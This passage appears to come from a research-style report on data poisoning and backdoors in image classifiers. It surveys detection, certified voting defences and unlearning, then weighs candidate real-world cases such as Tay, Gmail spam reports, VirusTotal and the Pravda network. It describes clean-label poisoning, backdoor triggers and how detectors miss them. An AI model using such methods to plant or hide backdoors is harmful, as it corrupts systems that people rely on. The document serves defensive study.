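where m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the pattern to raise the probability of the chosen class while keeping the mask small. Suppose nine out of ten classes need a patch of about 100 pixels, but "speed limit" needs only nine. The network probably has a shortcut to "speed limit", and the nine pixels suggest what the trigger looks like.

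In five rounds of image classification tests, the best trigger reconstruction methods had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Results depended heavily on the details of the method, since another team's version of the same approach reached only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds.

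Even a detector with the best of these figures would raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. A detector with an AUC of about 0.92 might catch roughly 85% of backdoored networks and wrongly flag 15% of clean ones. If 20 out of 2,000 downloaded networks had a backdoor, that detector would catch 17 of them and wrongly flag 297 clean ones.

Some of the alarms would concern real weaknesses that nobody planted. A network trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to label grass as "cow", and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much as they would a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. These shortcuts make it harder to tell whether somebody has tampered with a network, though the owner would presumably want to know about them.

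Trigger reconstruction assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same. In a 2024 competition, teams tried to reconstruct the triggers of 16 backdoors in one ImageNet network. They knew 12 of the backdoors in advance but not the other four. In a survey, 100 people then tried to identify the reconstructed triggers from lists of eight options. A team from the programme used other AI models to make its reconstructions look more natural. For its version of a clownfish patch, one of the 12 known triggers, 92% of the people chose correctly. Only 5% did so for a backdoor triggered by the texture of elephant skin, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Most other competitors also did badly on textures.

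The programme's second approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network on any pictures. It is faster, but it works best on small networks and when the examiner has clean and backdoored networks for comparison. In large networks, a backdoor changes too few of the weights to stand out.

Neither approach is designed to find the kind of targeted poisoning described in *Poison Frogs* or *Witches' Brew*. A network poisoned to misclassify one photograph of an otter has no trigger that works on other pictures, so a defender has nothing to reconstruct. If the proof in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* holds, a skilled supplier could also hide a backdoor from every practical test.

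### Limiting what one picture can do

The trainer can also limit the influence of every picture without trying to find the bad ones. Differentially private training, developed to protect the privacy of people in the data, caps the length of each picture's gradient and adds random noise to the total. If the cap is 1, a poisoned picture whose gradient has a length of 20 is scaled down to 1 and counts no more than any other picture at the cap.

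In its strict form, the method guarantees that adding one picture can't multiply the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε, where a smaller ε means more noise. With ε = 1, one poison image could raise the chance of a particular mistake from 1% to at most 2.7%. With five images, the limit is a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which is too large to give useful protection in this example. The guarantee therefore offers little against hundreds of images unless ε is tiny, although the noise might still disrupt an attack in practice.

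Geiping and colleagues tested differentially private training, which caps each example's gradient and adds noise, against the gradient matching attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. The researchers kept the cap fixed and increased the noise. Reducing the attack's success rate to below 15% lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

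They saved computing time by capping the gradient of each batch as a whole, so the experiment did not test the full method or its guarantee. Capping each picture separately might have given a better trade-off. But an attacker who knew the noise level had a simple and effective countermeasure, which was to add the same kind of noise while preparing his images. Differential privacy was still the only existing defence they found even partly effective against gradient matching.

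Peery's experiments suggest that Mixup and Cutmix can weaken the influence of single pictures, and these techniques can also improve accuracy. But neither comes with a guarantee.

### A vote with a guarantee

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) develops a scheme that takes a vote among networks trained on separate parts of the data, and proves a guarantee that holds whatever the poison looks like.

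A fixed rule assigns each training picture to a part. With 250 parts, the computer can add up the picture's pixel values, divide the sum by 250 and use the remainder as the part number. A picture with a sum of 400,123 then always goes into part 123, whatever else is in the collection. If the computer assigned the pictures in order instead, one extra picture could move all the later ones into different parts.

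Suppose the 250 networks vote on a photograph of an otter, and 150 choose "otter", 60 choose "dog" and 40 choose various other classes. An inserted poison image lands in one part of the training data, so it can change only one vote. At worst, it turns an "otter" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 44 such changes, "otter" still wins by 106 votes to 104. A 45th ties the vote, and the result then depends on the tie-breaking rule. An attacker who inserts fewer than 45 images therefore can't change the answer, even with complete knowledge of the networks.

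Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part of the collection and the new version may enter another. The 44 changes therefore cover only 22 altered pictures. The benchmark tests on CIFAR-10 usually let an attacker alter 1% of the pictures, which is 500 pictures, or up to 1,000 changes. Even a unanimous vote of 250 networks could tolerate no more than 125 changes.

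The example is also more favorable than the real results, because a lead of 90 votes is unusual. Each of the 250 networks learns from about 200 pictures and, on average, classifies only 35% of the test pictures correctly. The last column of the table shows how many insertions or deletions the vote is guaranteed to withstand while still classifying at least half of the test pictures correctly.

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
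|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

The method works well for digits, which a network can learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, even the 50-part vote classifies only 70% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with about 95% for one ResNet-18 trained on everything, but half of the vote's answers are safe against nine changes, or four altered pictures. With 1,000 parts, accuracy is below 50%, so the last column has no figure.

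These numbers are minimums. An answer without a guarantee may still be safe in practice, since gradient matching and similar attacks were not designed to work against dozens of networks that each train on only a fraction of the poison. But the guarantee is small for photographs, even though it is the reason for accepting such a large loss of accuracy.

False labels are much easier to withstand. If the owner trusts the pictures but not their labels, all the networks can share features learned from the whole collection without labels, and each network uses the labels in its own part only for the last step. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 networks trained this way is 89.0% accurate and withstands 392 false labels for half of the test pictures. This version does not protect against clean-label poison, because the attacker alters the pictures that the owner trusts.

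*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting's guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool networks trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version of voting that gives stronger guarantees by using each picture to train several networks.

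Voting schemes may have little room for improvement. If Wang and colleagues' conjecture is right, the existing schemes are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible. Larger guarantees would then have to come mainly from networks that need less data. Sharing features helped so much against false labels because it reduced the amount of data the networks needed.

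### Getting poison out again

An owner who knows which pictures are poisoned can fix the network by deleting them and training again from random weights. Deleting pictures at random is unreliable. Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the images from a poisoned ImageNet, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% removed, it succeeded in three out of five. The share of poison stayed about the same in these tests, so they don't show what would happen if a filter removed half of the poison and kept the clean pictures.

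Further training on clean pictures is cheaper, but a backdoor can survive it, as happened in the New York group's Swedish sign network and the CLIP experiments. Pruning targets the backdoor more directly. Some neurons respond almost only to the trigger, so the owner can run clean pictures through the network and remove the neurons that stay inactive. But a neuron can serve both the backdoor and ordinary recognition.

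TrojAI compared a simple form of pruning, which removes weights, with two newer repairs. Both compare the network's reaction to each incoming picture with its reactions to 300 reference pictures. One rejects suspicious pictures, while the other corrects the reaction and lets the network produce an output.

| Repair | Trigger still works | Accuracy of backdoored networks | Accuracy of clean networks |
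|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting reactions | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Pruning left the clean networks with only 51% accuracy, so an owner who prunes every download as a precaution would ruin many good networks. The correction method did far better, but it was trained on 288 sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors with patch triggers, and most owners have no such collection. It also leaves the backdoor in the weights and only intercepts its effects.

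Machine unlearning aims to make a trained network behave as if it had never been trained on certain pictures, without retraining it from scratch. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights. Neural Cleanse described a simple version for backdoors, in which the owner reconstructs the trigger, adds it to clean pictures with their correct labels, and trains the network a little further. The network then learns to ignore the reconstructed trigger, even if it is not the one the attacker used.

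Other unlearning methods need clean pictures. Han and colleagues list one, I-BAU, that uses 1,000 verified clean examples. In tests they cite, five defences with similar needs all failed even when less than 1% of the supposedly clean pictures were poisoned.

Targeted poisoning is harder to unlearn. The owner needs a nearly complete list of poison images, which the filters fail to provide. She also can't check whether unlearning worked unless she knows which picture the attacker was targeting, since the network's accuracy was normal even before unlearning. After several years of work on backdoors, Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is "still unsolved", because defenders can't be certain that no weakness remains.

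Exact unlearning is possible if the owner planned for it. In Levine and Feizi's scheme, each picture affects only one network, so the owner can delete a picture and retrain only that network. They report timings for CIFAR-10 split into 250 parts, where retraining one network takes about 35 seconds on one GPU and retraining all 250 takes almost two and a half hours. The owner still has to know which picture to delete, and the networks' combined vote is less accurate than a single network trained on all the pictures.

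### Who can use which defence

Dataset publishers are in the best position to find out where their pictures came from, but they have no say in how people train networks on them. Besides publishing hashes, they can record the pictures' sources and filter the collection before anyone trains on it. They could also pay experts to verify a few pictures for SAGE, but they would have to keep the list of those pictures private, because Han and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who knows which pictures are on it.

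A cloud provider has the uploaded pictures, the training procedure and the weights, so it can use almost every method described here. It can filter the data, add noise during training, have several models vote and search the trained model for triggers. Many of these methods reduce accuracy or take more computing time, which customers notice, whereas few would notice the poisoning. The provider also doesn't know which pictures came from an employee and which from an anonymous user. Its precautions don't protect customers if the provider itself is dishonest.

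The customer cannot see the weights or the training, so her best chance to find poison is before she uploads the data. She can record the source of every picture and run the filters on her own computer, using a public network to compute the features. Geiping and colleagues think the best protection is to secure the whole path by which data reaches the network, because neither human inspection nor outlier tests can be relied on to find clean-label poison.

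A user who sees only a model's predictions can't reconstruct triggers efficiently, because that requires gradients. They can still use STRIP, which overlays an incoming image on several others and checks whether the predictions vary. The predictions should vary for an ordinary image, but a strong trigger produces the same prediction each time. STRIP can't detect targeted poisoning, which has no trigger.

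She could even use the voting scheme, since it does not require access to the weights. She would divide her pictures into 50 parts by a fixed rule, order a training job for each part and count the predictions herself. She would pay for 50 jobs and 50 predictions per picture. The formal guarantee also assumes that training on the same pictures always produces the same network, which a cloud service may not promise. If the service starts every job from the same pretrained network, any poison in that network could affect all 50 votes.

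## Whether deployed systems have been poisoned

Most defences reduce accuracy or take up computing or staff time, so a customer has reason to ask whether anyone poisons systems in actual use. Some writers are sure that someone does. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and describes four cases as real-world. Two of these are research: the study by Carlini and colleagues of lapsed web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots, and a 2018 laboratory study in which altered patient data changed the doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, that a model recommended.

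The security company Trend Micro similarly says that a case it submitted to a public catalogue of attacks is based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but the catalogue lists the case as an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers had found more than 8,000 container registries, which store packaged software, open to the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents, so an attacker could have replaced the AI models inside, but the catalogue's entry doesn't record anyone doing so.

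### A test for a real case

A proven case should meet three conditions:

- Somebody contaminated the data deliberately.
- There is evidence that the contaminated data entered a model's training.
- Somebody measured a resulting change in a model that people were using.

The registries were open to outsiders, but that doesn't show that anyone contaminated them. The tests on Google's AutoML come closer to showing that a deployed system was poisoned. The researchers deliberately poisoned the data, Google's software trained on it, and some of the models gave the wrong answer, but none of those models was in use. Many people downloaded Fawkes, but the downloads don't show whether any company trained on cloaked photographs.

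The test is strict and identifies only proven cases. A successful secret attack would fail it for lack of evidence, so the test can't rule out other attacks.

### Attacks on image systems

The catalogue is ATLAS, kept by MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation. MITRE marks each case study as an incident or an exercise. It also rates the evidence behind each technique, and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) explains the ratings. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

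The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates training data poisoning "Realized", but that rating covers every kind of AI system. Of the first 37 case studies, 11 are incidents, and only two of these involve poisoning. One concerns a chatbot and the other concerns malware samples.

Five of the 11 incidents involve software that recognises faces or pictures.

| Target | What happened | Kind of attack |
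|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a Shanghai tax office | Two people got past the face check by hijacking the camera feed, and collected $77 million with fake invoices | evasion |
| Clearview AI | An outside researcher could register for the company's private code store and reach 70,000 video samples | misconfiguration |
| ID.me, an identity checker | A man in wigs matched selfies to forged driving licences and received at least $3.4 million in benefits | fraud |
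| A commercial detector of phishing pages | Phishers altered brand logos so that an image model missed them | evasion |
| Identity checks at financial firms | Criminals sold a tool that makes false documents and selfie videos | evasion |

None of these people altered training data, so none of the five cases meets the test. The Clearview case came closest to a poisoning attack. MITRE notes that someone with access to the training data could have made the deployed model misclassify whatever they chose. But the *Case Studies Page*, an early version of the catalogue, records that nobody used any technique against the model itself.

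Some of the exercises show that deployed image classifiers are open to attack. Microsoft researchers examined apps from Google's app store and found 54 in which they could have planted a backdoor, including apps for recognising banknotes and checking faces. Their method adds a malicious component to the finished model inside the app, without using poisoned images. MITRE's "Poison AI Model" technique covers both changing a model's weights directly and training it on poisoned data, and MITRE rates it only "Demonstrated".

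A teaching text from eCampusOntario describes a possible case involving images. Extremists submitted photographs of portable ovens on wheels, falsely tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to influence Google's image results. But a search engine can return a picture because the words beside it match the query. The incident is evidence of poisoning only if Google trained a model on those pictures, and the text contains no indication that it did.

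In 2023, Carlini and colleagues searched two large collections of web images for signs that someone had bought lapsed domains to plant pictures, and found nothing malicious. Their search could only detect pictures that had changed since the collections were compiled, so it would have missed altered pictures that someone had posted on their own site from the start. MITRE's July 2026 edition still lists the study as an exercise.

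### Tay

The best-known candidate is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft designed it to learn from its conversations, and users of the forum 4chan organised to send it racist and abusive messages. According to Hershkovitz, within 16 hours and after more than 96,000 tweets, Tay was posting racist statements and Holocaust denial. Microsoft shut it down within a day of launch and apologised.

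The contamination was certainly deliberate and its result was public, but it is less clear how much of the abuse Tay had learned. Tay's "repeat after me" command made it repeat whatever a user typed, so an abusive tweet produced that way required no learning. Only tweets that nobody dictated could be evidence of learning. According to MITRE's account, in a copy at PromptRiskDB, the attackers used the command to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay later directed the same kind of abuse at users who had not prompted or provoked it.

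If that account is right, Tay meets every part of the test except measurement, since nobody seems to have counted the unprompted tweets. But Microsoft said only that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, and Hershkovitz notes that the company never disclosed what the vulnerability was. So outsiders can't tell whether the conversations had changed the model's weights or Tay was drawing on stored recent phrases.

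Tay is also a poor guide to the risk for an image classifier. It took in material from strangers and used it publicly within hours, apparently with little filtering. A classifier trained on a cloud service normally learns from a fixed dataset and stays the same until the customer retrains it.

### False reports to Gmail

Four years of laboratory work on spam filters ended in 2008 with the dictionary attack by Nelson and colleagues. Ten years later, in *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) drew on his experience protecting Google's services to describe attacks on Gmail's deployed filter. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

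The dictionary attack altered messages, but these attackers did not need to, because users' reports serve as labels. Anyone with an account can submit a false report, and people with many accounts can submit many.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute. Suppose attackers control 2,000 accounts and report 500 messages from each, while honest users supply 4 million labels. The attackers' million false labels are then 20% of the total. If the filter's owner accepts at most five reports per account, only 10,000 of them count, or about 0.25% of the total. Criminals respond by buying more accounts, and Bursztein describes an active black market in them.

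He also advises comparing each newly trained filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and ordinary messages. Both checks suit the attack he describes, which is only worthwhile if it shifts the boundary for a lot of spam. They would probably miss an attack intended to get a single photograph of an otter classified as a Labrador, unless that photograph were in the fixed set.

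The evidence of intent is stronger for Gmail than for any other candidate, because it comes from the people under attack and concerns repeated attempts with an obvious motive. But Bursztein does not say how many of the false reports got into the training data, or whether the filter let through more spam afterwards. Gmail is therefore a proven case of attempted poisoning, though the attempts may all have failed.

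Bursztein also counts attacks on rating systems as data poisoning. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the rankings in Apple's and Google's app stores. Such an attack could work without any machine learning, since a low average rating already hurts an app.

### Malware samples that would not run

The other poisoning incident in MITRE's list took place on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files and security companies study them. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is software that locks files until the victim pays. Somebody had used a program called metame to rewrite a real sample into many variants. The variants shared between 74% and 98% of their code, and all had the same compile time, which suggested a single source.

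The *Case Studies Page* adds that most of the variants would not run. Several security companies still began to classify them as the ransomware, and the page concludes that the variants had poisoned the data used to train models to recognise that family.

The classifications are weaker evidence of poisoning than they seem. A detector already trained on the family would probably flag a file that shares most of the family's code, whether or not the file works, and could do so before training on any of the variants. To show poisoning, somebody would have to compare detectors before and after they trained on the variants and find, for example, more false alarms on harmless files afterward. Neither account includes such a comparison.

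The uploader's purpose is also unknown. It may have been to spoil the training data, or equally to test which variants the detectors would catch. The VirusTotal incident is a plausible case of poisoning, but it is clear only that someone flooded a shared collection with strange files.

### Nightshade and the "poison AI" movement

Some people now poison data openly. Nightshade, a program that Shawn Shan and colleagues made for artists, slightly alters a picture before the artist posts it, so that an image generator trained on the picture learns something wrong. People see almost no difference. The attack aims to spoil what the generator draws for particular prompts, such as a request for a dog, and the artist can leave the picture's caption correct.

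Many artists can alter pictures of the same subject, which gives them an advantage over a single attacker. They also don't have to break into anything, because developers collect the pictures themselves. But one of the objections to Fawkes also applies to Nightshade, because a developer can train a detector on pictures altered with Nightshade and could then leave the pictures it detects out of training. *LightShed* (Foerster et al., 2025) reports a detector that recognised Nightshade's pictures with about 99.98% accuracy.

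By 2026, Nightshade was part of a broader movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to make future models less useful by feeding them bad material. Some propose flooding the web with misleading AI-written text. Others upload corrupted information and hope that developers will collect it. Supporters hope that unreliable models will discourage companies from scraping creative work.

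They announce their intent, but TechRadar reports no model that has got worse as a result. It says that AI companies filter and review their data before training, which makes a commercial model much harder to poison than a Wikipedia paragraph. It also says that systems built for hospitals, banks or government agencies may be easier targets, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

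That fits what the experiments suggest about small collections, but it is a problem for the movement, whose members want to damage the largest models. They scatter their material over the open web, so a hospital that trains a classifier on its own scans would collect almost none of it. If the movement does harm anyone, it may be a small developer who scrapes the web and can't afford much filtering.

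### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. Hershkovitz describes more than 180 fraudulent news sites, whose operators also cited them in Wikipedia. Investigators found over 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, nearly four fifths of them in the Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580) editions.

Hershkovitz says that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data" and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot use the planted sources in training. The link counts show that the material was available to anyone who collected text from Wikipedia, but not which developer collected it, whether it survived filtering, or what a model learned from it.

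A second piece of evidence is that popular chatbots cite websites in the network, according to research by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported by ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government. This is a real effect on products in use, but it probably isn't a result of training.

Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and put the text of the pages they find into the model's input. The model writes an answer from that text, but its weights stay the same. If the chatbot finds a false article this way, it may repeat the falsehood and link to the page, but it would stop once somebody removed that page from the search results. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* also lists the text that a deployed system looks up while answering and the data used in training as different places of attack.

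A model that had learned a falsehood in training would still repeat it with web search switched off, and deleting the website would make no difference until the developer trained a new model. An investigator could therefore ask a chatbot the same questions with and without search. If the false answers disappear without search, the cause is retrieval.

A model that repeated the Pravda network's false claims without using search might still have learned them from Russian state media or from people arguing about them. To trace the claims to the network, an investigator would need to find the model repeating a phrase or an invented detail that appeared only on the network's sites, or compare the model with one trained on the same text without those sites. Only the developers could easily make that comparison. No one has yet produced such evidence, so although the network is a proven campaign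 to manipulate what chatbots say, its effect on training is unknown.

An image classifier usually does not retrieve stored data when it classifies a picture. The closest case to retrieval in the image experiments is the Fawkes test on Amazon's face recognition service, which compared new photographs with stored ones.

### What governments have said

Official documents from 2025 treat poisoning as a danger to prepare for. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and domestic and foreign partner agencies published guidance on securing the data used in AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the guidance advises organisations to verify where data came from when they collect it and to check its quality. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for AI systems in national security to be robust and "secure-by-design", and for agencies to share information about threats.

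Advice to take precautions against poisoning does not show that any attack has occurred. ExecutiveGov's article, which also advertises a defence conference, names no military system that an adversary has poisoned. It gives only a hypothetical example, in which an adversary manipulates how enemy vehicles look in the pictures used to train an image classifier that identifies targets.

In his memorandum, which had support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry, Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents in public model repositories to contractors and hackers aligned with states. He gives no example at that point, and the works he cites include Gu and colleagues' backdoor experiments of 2017, in which the researchers attacked only their own networks. Governments may know of cases that they keep secret, but the published assessments contain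 none that meets the test.

### Two readings of the silence

One explanation is that few people have tried. An attacker who wants to make money by fooling a face recognition system can wear a wig or feed a false video to the camera, and frauds in MITRE's list have succeeded this way. Poisoning takes longer, may fail, and requires someone else to train on the poisoned pictures.

The other explanation is that targeted poisoning succeeds unnoticed, because the model stays accurate apart from one odd mistake. Hershkovitz adds that owners usually have no clean version of a model to compare theirs with, and that many can't see the data their suppliers used. He also says that at realistic levels of poison, detectors do little better than guessing, although the study he cites for this concerns AI systems that write code.

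The known cases are consistent with both explanations. If few people have tried poisoning, we would expect crude attacks by people with easy access, such as the users who manipulated Tay and the Gmail spammers. We would expect the same cases if quiet attacks go unnoticed, because these attacks were easy to notice. McAfee found the ransomware variants because there were suddenly so many of them.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. Suppose there have been n attacks on deployed image classifiers, and each had a chance d of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none became public is

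(1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 5%, ten attacks would all stay hidden 60% of the time, but a hundred would do so only 0.6% of the time, so the silence would be good evidence against a hundred attacks and poor evidence against ten. If d is only 0.1%, even a hundred attacks would all stay hidden 90% of the time, and the silence would be almost no evidence against them.

The disagreement is therefore largely about d, and there are reasons to think d is low. The *Case Studies Page* says that AI systems in use have little or no logging. It also asks contributors to make sure they have permission to share a case, so a company can keep its case out. Trend Micro says that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies between 2020 and Trend Micro's own submission, and a catalogue that small can't be expected to include every attack.

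Evidence other than a model's accuracy can expose an attacker. The benefit fraud came to light through the false claims and payments. Someone who poisoned a face recognition system to steal money would leave similar traces, and an investigator might ask why the system had accepted the wrong face. The investigator could still blame an ordinary error, particularly if nobody had kept the training pictures.

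The two explanations lead to different predictions. If few people have tried poisoning, audits of training sets and downloaded models should keep finding nothing, and cases should begin to appear when poisoning becomes cheaper than the alternatives or when someone finds a way to profit from it. If attacks have gone unnoticed, better audits should find old ones, including in models that their owners had trusted for years. Confessions, leaks and court cases would also reveal some.

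The audits so far slightly favour the explanation that poisoning of deployed systems is rare. Carlini and colleagues looked for traces that don't depend on a model's accuracy and found none, but they checked for only one method in two collections. Scans of public model repositories mostly look for hostile code, so they provide little evidence about backdoors in the weights. Attackers who want money have easier methods, which seems enough to explain the lack of reported cases. Sabotage by an insider or a state is harder to judge, because the attacker may need only one wrong answer and the victim may have strong reasons not to disclose it.
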